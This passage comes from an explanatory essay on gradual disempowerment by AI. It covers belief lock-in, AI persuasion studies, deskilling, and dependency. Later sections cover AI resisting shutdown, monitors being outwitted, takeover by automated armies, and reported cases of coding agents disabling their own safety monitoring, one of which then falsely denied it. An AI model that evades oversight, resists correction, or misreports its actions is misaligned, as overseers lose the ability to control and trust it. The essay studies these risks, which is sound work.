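If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, nobody's does. With 100 people and equal weights, the threshold is a weight of 0.10:

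| Weight given each way | Product | Confidence left from the first round after 20 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.015 times the original |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | the same as the original |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 45 times the original |

Above the threshold, confidence in the early measurements grows so fast that later ones hardly count.

The proof doesn't show how wrong the final belief would be. The errors of 100 people mostly cancel out when the AI averages them, so the group could get stuck very close to the truth. A mistake that most people start with is more dangerous, because the group could no longer correct it when better evidence arrived.

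A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in either. If an AI gives each of a million users a millionth of full weight, the product exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people can check facts and that AI can learn from sources other than human opinion. They leave open how much this would weaken the loop.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, for example on whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views and reported back. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the simulated people were all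 the same model, were told how much to trust the expert, and never received new evidence.

### A year of real conversations

To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the users' concepts were. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

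If the loop narrows people's thinking, the diversity of these concepts should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also examined the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human writing. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates might be due to the new version. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test.

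They checked this by following the most active 1 percent of users and adjusting for language, time and other differences. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. For those two measures, each update was associated with a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much values vary), based on the variation left after the adjustments. The six measures overlap a good deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

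Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. A new version of the chatbot might have attracted different uses. The drop they measured is also far from what they feared, because people who ask a chatbot about a narrower range of subjects haven't necessarily come to agree about them, let alone on something false. The formal model is a good reason to look for lock-in of beliefs, but the chat data don't show that lock-in has begun.

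### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe another way beliefs can go wrong. They think of culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others exploit human weaknesses, but the damage has had a limit so far because every idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on. A sect that forbade eating would soon die out, and societies with ruinous customs tended to lose out to their neighbours.

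AI could remove this limit. If AI systems write, choose and spread ideas, an ideology could keep growing after ruining its human followers. It could also change faster than people learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have taken decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games.

In 2023, a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of chatbot behaviour that spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so it became part of the text that later models learned from. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from another company.

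Tom Davidson accepted in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture would lose an important limit, but he expected people to remain the paying audience. Even if AI produced nearly everything they read and watched, it would have to make what they wanted to buy. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Few people would pay for an ideology that called for their deaths. Davidson didn't consider this conclusive, and thought the danger would be much greater if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

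Jan Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what the audience wants, so the audience's money is not an independent check. He also argued that people with almost no economic power can influence people with a great deal. He gave the example of anonymous accounts on X, run from India and Pakistan, that he believed had influenced Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produced culture. A commenter expected those owners to use the systems mainly to make money, as clickbait publishers already do.

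Davidson's check works best when an idea harms some people quickly and leaves others unharmed, as a phone addiction does. It works less well on an idea that brings success at first and harms everyone later. A company that believed in handing decisions to AI as fast as possible might grow richer than its rivals for years, and people who copied the successful would adopt that belief too.

Another, more hopeful commenter suggested that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because hardly anyone who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI could supply cheap wit to every side, so groups that paid for 1 percent of content might be able to compete with groups that paid for the other 99 percent. This assumes that quality matters much more than quantity once content is good enough.

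### What one conversation can do

Recent experiments suggest that quantity matters a great deal, at least within a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading AI models against people who had trained to persuade and could win up to £1,000 for doing it well. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table compares the results with those of chats about non-political topics.

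| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They did as well as the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The restrictions cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

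Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

The AI could also get people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

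These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found AI to be strongly persuasive, with leading models outperforming standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 participants. But in all these studies, the researchers arranged for the persuasion to happen. People who use a chatbot for something else, such as planning a holiday, may never encounter political persuasion from it.

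### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of these had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

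| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The shift of 1 point could easily have been chance, because the plausible range ran from −1.6 to 3.7.

The effect was small partly because conversations rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had seen it mention the policy. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end.

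But rarity explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who met the argument because of it, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably a much weaker argument than a whole discussion. Sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words in a conversation with the hidden instruction and 212 in an open one.

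Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that pushed users harder would probably lose more of them.

### Whether AI could hide a decline

To hide a decline from the public, AI would have to persuade people strongly without their noticing. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation had a strong effect, but participants rated it far more likely than a chat about autumn to be an attempt to persuade them. The hidden arguments were much harder to notice but had little effect.

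Suppose 60 percent of voters think AI-run institutions are failing them. A shift of 1 point would leave 59 percent, still a clear majority for change. A shift of 21 points would leave 39 percent, but someone would have to draw nearly every voter into a long argument, and probably do it again before the effect wore off. Neither Velez and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the effects of repeated open conversations would accumulate.

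This is good evidence that a company couldn't quietly reverse public opinion by changing a chatbot's instructions. It's weaker evidence about a society that depends on AI for most of its information. Velez and colleagues tested one chatbot on one issue for two months, while their participants' other sources of news stayed the same. They gave it a deliberately mild instruction and didn't train it to persuade. They also didn't study AI systems that manipulate people to protect themselves. On the other hand, they paid participants to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so a similar campaign on a more divisive subject might achieve even less.

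A decline in people's own lives would also differ from a debate about basic income. People know when they have lost a job, so the decline would be harder to hide. But they might ask a chatbot why it happened and whether others were doing better, and the chatbot could then give its account without having to raise the subject.

Creating ambiguity also doesn't require changing people's minds. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's existing political views. It made people less confident for up to 21 days, but didn't make them more confident. If that holds more widely, AI may be better at making critics doubt themselves than at making anyone enthusiastic about the new arrangement. In Clarke's account, doubt is enough to delay a correction.

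Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch hidden persuasion by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and looking for changes in the answers. This should work well against a company that secretly adds a political instruction, but less well against the slow loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, in which the models and their users drift together. An auditor could compare a new model's answers with an old one's, but would have to decide whether each change was a distortion or an improvement, perhaps after years of learning from the same models.

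## Doctors and programmers who lose skills to AI

Even people who agreed that something had gone wrong might no longer be able to do without the systems responsible. In Clarke's thought experiment, research shows that electricity causes long-term harm. People look for ways to modify the grid and try to prove the research wrong, but they don't switch off the power. Society might survive without electricity, but it would be far less stable. Countries, still armed with today's weapons, would trust one another less and be more likely to fight. Even if giving up electricity were still the better choice, competition, lobbying and honest disagreement could prevent it.

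Switching off a widely used AI system could leave patients untreated and goods undelivered. The interruption might last only hours or days if people could take over the work. It would last months or years if they had forgotten how to do it or had never learned. If the schools that could have taught them had also closed, it would last even longer, because somebody would first have to train the teachers.

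Suppose a country once had 100,000 doctors, and only 1,000 people there can still practise medicine without AI. If each can train two others in ten years, their number triples every decade and gets back to 100,000 in about 42 years. If 10,000 are left, it takes about 21 years. Both figures ignore retirement. If nobody were left, people would have to relearn medicine from books or from the AI systems they were trying to replace.

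Clarke expected dependency on AI to go deeper than dependency on earlier inventions. Farming and industry also made some skills obsolete, but most stages of production still needed people. In Christiano's scenario, for the first time, most people would not be needed to keep the economy running.

### Training for a job that may disappear

People can lose a skill before AI has mastered it. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and schools and employers will spend less on teaching it, a process called anticipatory disinvestment.

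Suppose training costs $200,000 and raises a person's income by $20,000 a year for 40 years, a total of $800,000. If the student thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that a machine will wipe out the extra income for good, the expected extra income falls to about $331,000. At 10 percent it falls to about $177,000, less than the training costs, so the student will choose something else even if the machine never arrives.

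Shortages of skilled workers should limit the damage, since the few people who do train can charge more, and higher pay attracts students. But employers may respond to a shortage by buying more AI, which would confirm the fears of students who chose not to train. Employers also do much of the training themselves, by giving beginners simple work. The reduced hiring at the companies Anthropic interviewed could be an early sign of anticipatory disinvestment, in which people invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, or it could be the result of an ordinary rise in productivity.

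### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI weakens existing skills comes from colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on the "off" days in the three months after.

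Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In a comment carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London,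 suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which often happens by chance.

Another figure in the study makes the workload explanation more plausible. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had the tool. If the tool helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined because of AI.

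*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

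| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

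These results don't flatly contradict the Polish ones. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range still includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had been gaining experience for two years, which could hide a loss of skill. The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once the AI is gone.

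Reduced attention would fit the speed of the Polish decline. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what adenomas look like, but they might pay less attention once they are used to a machine that looks for them. Attention should be much quicker to restore than knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

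### Learning to program with an assistant

The doctors in Poland had trained long before they had AI. People who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and the evidence for this is stronger.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the marks (reported in the paper as 17 percent). They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check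 what an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
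| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. So the experiment is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but only weak evidence about which habits prevent the loss. It also measured learning within about an hour, and nobody checked whether the programmers without AI still knew more a month later. The assistant used GPT-4o, an old model that only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expected that tools that write code unprompted would reduce learning further.

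The experiment's trial runs accidentally produced some evidence of dependence on AI. In the first, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent of participants in the next run still did. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record people's screens.

Other studies broadly agree, though one found an important exception among some competitive programmers. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available, though this may be because weaker players asked more often. People also asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose work showed stronger signs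 of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this didn't hold for users linked to elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a shift toward AI-like work was even associated with better results when AI was not allowed.

A contest that bans AI gives people a reason to learn the skill and screens out those who haven't. The study can't separate these two effects because users were not randomly assigned to contests. But if the incentive to learn has a large effect, a profession could let people learn with AI and still protect their skills by testing them without it.

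None of this shows that a whole profession is losing its skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such a loss would be hard to detect. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Data from AI companies cover millions of people but mostly record how they use abilities they already have. A company could therefore report rising output for years while its newest employees learned less than their predecessors.

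### Dependence in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since the researchers couldn't see what people truly valued, they mostly counted conversations that could disempower someone.

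One AI model filtered out conversations in which disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the rating covers | What "severe" means | Frequency |
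|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance or dependency | The user can't function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |

Sharma and colleagues treated dependency as something that makes disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. At a rate of 1 in 2,500, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 40,000 that show severe dependency. Fewer people than that would be involved, because someone this dependent probably has several conversations a day.

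Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average when they seemed to have acted on the AI's advice against their own values. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore make dependence worse without intending to. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people's behaviour had changed or only who gave ratings.

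The study contains little about lost skills. Its filter removed technical conversations, so a programmer who can no longer write code without Claude would probably not appear in its figures. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, but they still get where they want to go.

### When it is too late to leave

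The example of navigating by the stars is a strong reply to Clarke, because people depend on many technologies and are mostly better off for it. Dependence becomes a problem only if people later have a good reason to stop using a technology or change it. The danger is that the difficulty of doing so may grow faster than their awareness of that reason.

Suppose an AI-run system does $1 billion of harm a year and would cost $5 billion to replace now. If lost skills raise that cost by 10 percent a year, and the government counts the benefits of replacement over 20 years, replacing the system stops being worthwhile after about 15 years. If the government counts the benefits over 100 years, it has about 31 years. After that point, replacement would still be possible but would cost more than it saved, even if nobody resisted it.

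Sahoo argues that governments would reach such a point through ordinary budgeting. Once human expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it takes years of spending, and each year the money would do more immediate good elsewhere. So an institution that could in theory recover never does. However, the simulations behind this argument have much of what they are meant to show built into their assumptions. A serious failure of the AI could also suddenly change a government's priorities, though new funding couldn't make up for the years of training already lost.

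The present evidence is a long way from showing lock-in. The Polish doctors could still do colonoscopies, the programmers could have read the Trio manual, medical schools are still training doctors, and most companies still keep people in charge of important decisions. If dependency on AI does lock anything in, it will probably be because people never learned a skill, rather than because experts got a little worse at it.

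### What pilots practise

Airlines show that a profession can rely on machines and still keep its manual skills. Autopilot does most of the flying on a typical flight. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew mishandled the controls, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Pilots also return regularly to simulators, where they practise emergencies and must pass checks.

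Simulator training costs airlines money even when nothing goes wrong. If a pilot works 200 days a year and spends four of them in a simulator, the airline gives up 2 percent of the pilot's working time and also pays for the simulator and the instructors. Regulators require every airline to provide the training, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. Without a similar rule, a hospital or software company that kept up its staff's manual skills could be undercut by competitors that didn't.

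In medicine, having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills might harm some patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital switched the AI off for one patient in ten to keep its doctors in practice, it would miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 1,000. If AI helps as little in everyday use as it helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, the hospital would miss almost no additional adenomas by switching it off, but it would also have little reason to buy the tool.

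Switching off the AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without it, and if AI caused the decline, that unassisted work didn't prevent it. A simulator session differs because the pilot knows that something will go wrong and an examiner is watching.

A society that couldn't afford this for every job could keep a smaller group of experts who still work and teach without AI. In the earlier example, keeping 10,000 doctors instead of 1,000 cut the recovery time from 42 years to 21. Keeping such a group is much cheaper than training everyone, but 21 years is still a very long gap.

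### Changing suppliers

People can depend on AI without depending on one company's AI. A clinic unhappy with its colonoscopy software can buy another product, and a comparison that Pedersen and colleagues cite found only minor differences between makers. The freedom to switch stops a supplier from raising its prices at will and lets customers replace a system that behaves badly. Some AI agents cheated far more often than others in Gray Swan's tests, so a company could gain a great deal by changing models.

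Switching suppliers also protects against breakdowns, as long as the suppliers don't fail together. If three suppliers are each down 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three are down at once for about half a minute a year. But if every supplier rents computers from the same cloud company, and that company is down 0.2 percent of the time, customers are without AI for more than 17 hours a year, however many suppliers they use.

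Switching to another supplier's AI does not restore lost skills. Doctors who have become careless when working without AI will be just as careless after their clinic changes brands. Switching also does not help when customers or regulators reward all suppliers for the same numbers, so that every system pursues the same flawed proxy. And a buyer has to know which system is better. A software company whose employees can no longer find errors in code would have to rely on the suppliers' own claims, or on another AI, to choose a replacement.

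## AI systems that resist correction

A clinic that finds better colonoscopy software can usually install it, because the old program does not resist. Clarke's last mechanism, opposition, is the possibility that more capable systems would try to prevent their own replacement. Clarke and Rohin Shah both saw opposition as one of the main reasons a loss of control might be permanent.

An AI system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on why it is hard to design useful AI agents that people can reliably switch off, notes that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can do more to achieve them while it is running.

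If the system pursues a proxy, its score on that proxy would fall even if people left it running and changed only its goal. Suppose a police system has kept residents feeling safe partly by hiding its failures. As Clarke noted, their reported sense of security would fall if someone switched the system off. By that measure, the correction would be a failure. The further the proxy has drifted from what people want, the more the score would fall when they correct the system.

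### How far ahead a system plans

Clarke's example of a fairly safe system was a police service that minimises complaints before the end of the day. Suppose it normally gets 100 complaints a day, and officials plan to replace it in ten days with a more honest system that will get 150. The service could campaign to stop the replacement, but this would take officers away from other work and cause 30 extra complaints on each of the ten days. The table assumes the campaign is certain to succeed.

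| Period over which the service counts complaints | Effect of the campaign on the total |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 more |
| 10 days | 300 more |
| 16 days | No change |
| 30 days | 700 fewer |
| 1 year | 17,450 fewer |

A service that considers only today's complaints has no reason to campaign against its replacement, however clever it is, but one that considers a year's complaints has a reason to try even if the campaign has only a 2 percent chance of success. The threat of replacement won't deter it much, since officials were going to replace it anyway. *The shutdown problem* proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether people press the off button.

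A patient AI system is harmless if it lacks the means to act on long-term plans. A program that could only assign patrols might count complaints over a century, but it would still have no way to run a campaign. For this reason, Clarke thought people would have better prospects in a world of many narrow AI services than in one of general systems.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the narrow world might not last. Companies and governments gain a lot from AI that can plan far ahead on open-ended problems, so each has a reason to build it, even if all of them suffer later. Kosoy is probably right that they will want such AI, but an agent can work on a long task without having a goal that extends beyond it. For example, a developer could score a construction agent only on the bridge as it stands at handover. Such a limit would be harder to set for an agent that has to maximise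 a company's profits for as long as the company exists.

A system could also make correction less likely without planning to. Clarke cites Russell's claim that algorithms built to maximise clicks make people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. If the claim is right, an algorithm could make users less interested in reform without having any concept of reform. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had only a small effect, which suggests that such changes may be slow, though the chatbot had not been trained to persuade.

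### Using AI to watch AI

People could look for influence-seeking systems and remove them before they become entrenched. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano called such efforts "immune systems". These efforts work only while whoever runs them knows more than the influence-seeking systems. Once a dishonest bookkeeping program understands the accounts better than its auditor does, it can behave well wherever she is likely to look. An automated auditor might keep up, but its training could also select for influence-seeking.

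Christiano also worried that influence-seeking AI systems might take over the safeguards meant to suppress them and use those safeguards to extend their influence. He thought similar selection could happen across an economy without any single training run, as engineers adjusted automated companies and kept whatever worked.

Inspections can contain influence-seeking AI systems without catching all of them. Suppose these systems do 1 percent of all work, and their output grows 20 percent a year relative to everyone else's. They would do half the work after about 25 years. A single inspection that removed nine-tenths of them would delay this by about 13 years, but inspections that removed one in six every year would hold their share at 1 percent indefinitely. That rate would be hard to keep up, because the systems that survive tend to be the ones inspectors find hardest to catch.

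The suppressor can also have an advantage without being more intelligent, if it can read the other system's reasoning. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers this kind of access. Automated immune systems already use it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text it uses to plan them.

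*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to UK AISI, no other method can yet fully replace reading models' visible reasoning.

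These results support one important step in Christiano's argument, because monitors are losing an advantage that didn't require them to be smarter than the systems they watched. But the results only concern how well people could catch a misbehaving agent. They don't show how often agents misbehave, or that the monitors have started to seek influence.

Christiano expected fairly weak monitors to be useful for a long time. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, he argued that most ways for an AI to corrupt people's sensors would pass through intermediate stages that left hints. A weaker AI could spot these hints, and developers could then train the behaviour away. He thought this would eventually stop working, but quite late.

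### Two cases at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so.

OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hadn't determined whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents running software without monitoring.

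Over-persistence means pursuing an assigned task past limits that people would want the agent to respect. An influence-seeking agent acts to gain or keep influence whatever its task is. The two can look identical in a single incident, so researchers would have to change the circumstances to tell them apart. An agent that weakens a safeguard only because it seems to be in the way of the task should leave it alone if researchers change the task so that the safeguard no longer seems to be in the way, and usually also if they clearly tell the agent to preserve it. An influence-seeking agent would have a reason to weaken oversight even if doing so slowed the task down, especially if the change would last after the task was finished.

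An AI system that seeks influence would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence that a system is not over-persistent than that it is not seeking influence.

The two OpenAI cases fit over-persistence better. Both agents were doing ordinary jobs, and neither is known to have gained anything except progress on its job. Over-persistence explains the false denial less well, although an agent that had learned to report success might produce one without planning to hide what it had done. Two cases are too few to show how common either kind of behaviour is. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, which should provide better evidence.

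Over-persistence could still hinder correction. If very many agents treated oversight as an obstacle to their work, people would know less about what was going wrong. But agents that are only trying to finish their own tasks have no reason to work together against a reform, and developers can look for this behavior and train against it. The evidence so far is of much weaker opposition than Clarke feared.

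### Automated armies

Resistance from software would matter less if people could still physically shut it down. Commenting under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. By that stage, he wrote, every effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome. He pointed to a Vox article that took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people.

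Christiano agreed that military control was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because humanity could lose more easily in ways other than a straightforward war. He worried that talk of robot armies would make unity look like a solution, when it could only delay failure. Shulman answered that AI would end up controlling the means of force either way, and that people needed to understand this to see the eventual outcome.

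Shulman's point matters most for whether a loss of control would be permanent. If an automated tax office refuses to accept a new policy, a government can have police cut its power, but not if the police depend on the same systems. Resistance to correction is far more dangerous when the AI systems also run the forces people would use to correct them. A country could reduce this risk by keeping some human soldiers and police, or by buying AI systems from unrelated suppliers, but it might then fall behind a rival that accepted the risk.

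People might not have long to take such precautions. Christiano guessed that a robot takeover could follow within about a year of things going seriously wrong, mostly because he expected technology to be advancing very fast by then. He thought the best chance to prevent disaster would come earlier, while the machines still seemed to behave acceptably.

### Whether partly aligned AI would last

Shulman also doubted that the situation in Part I, where AI systems serve people badly but don't revolt, would last long. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and if they had lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He could imagine a mixed outcome, such as AI taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

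Tom Davidson made a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expected people to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Even one million of them would do 100 million years of thinking in a year. If they were aligned well enough to make real progress, each improvement would make the next generation of AI researchers more reliable.

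If AI systems working on alignment were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work while pretending to help, and the danger would then be the more familiar kind of AI takeover. Davidson also considered systems that cared only about their reward for the task at hand. They wouldn't try very hard to solve alignment, but they wouldn't hide the problem either, so he thought people would probably notice and try to fix it.

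This argument depends on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. A million fast researchers are little help if their reviewers approve whatever looks convincing, because approval then becomes another proxy. It is fairly easy to check whether an agent leaves a safeguard alone in a given test, but much harder to check whether an AI adviser recommends what its client would want after years of reflection. AI might therefore solve the more obvious alignment problems and leave unsolved the ones that matter most for gradual disempowerment.

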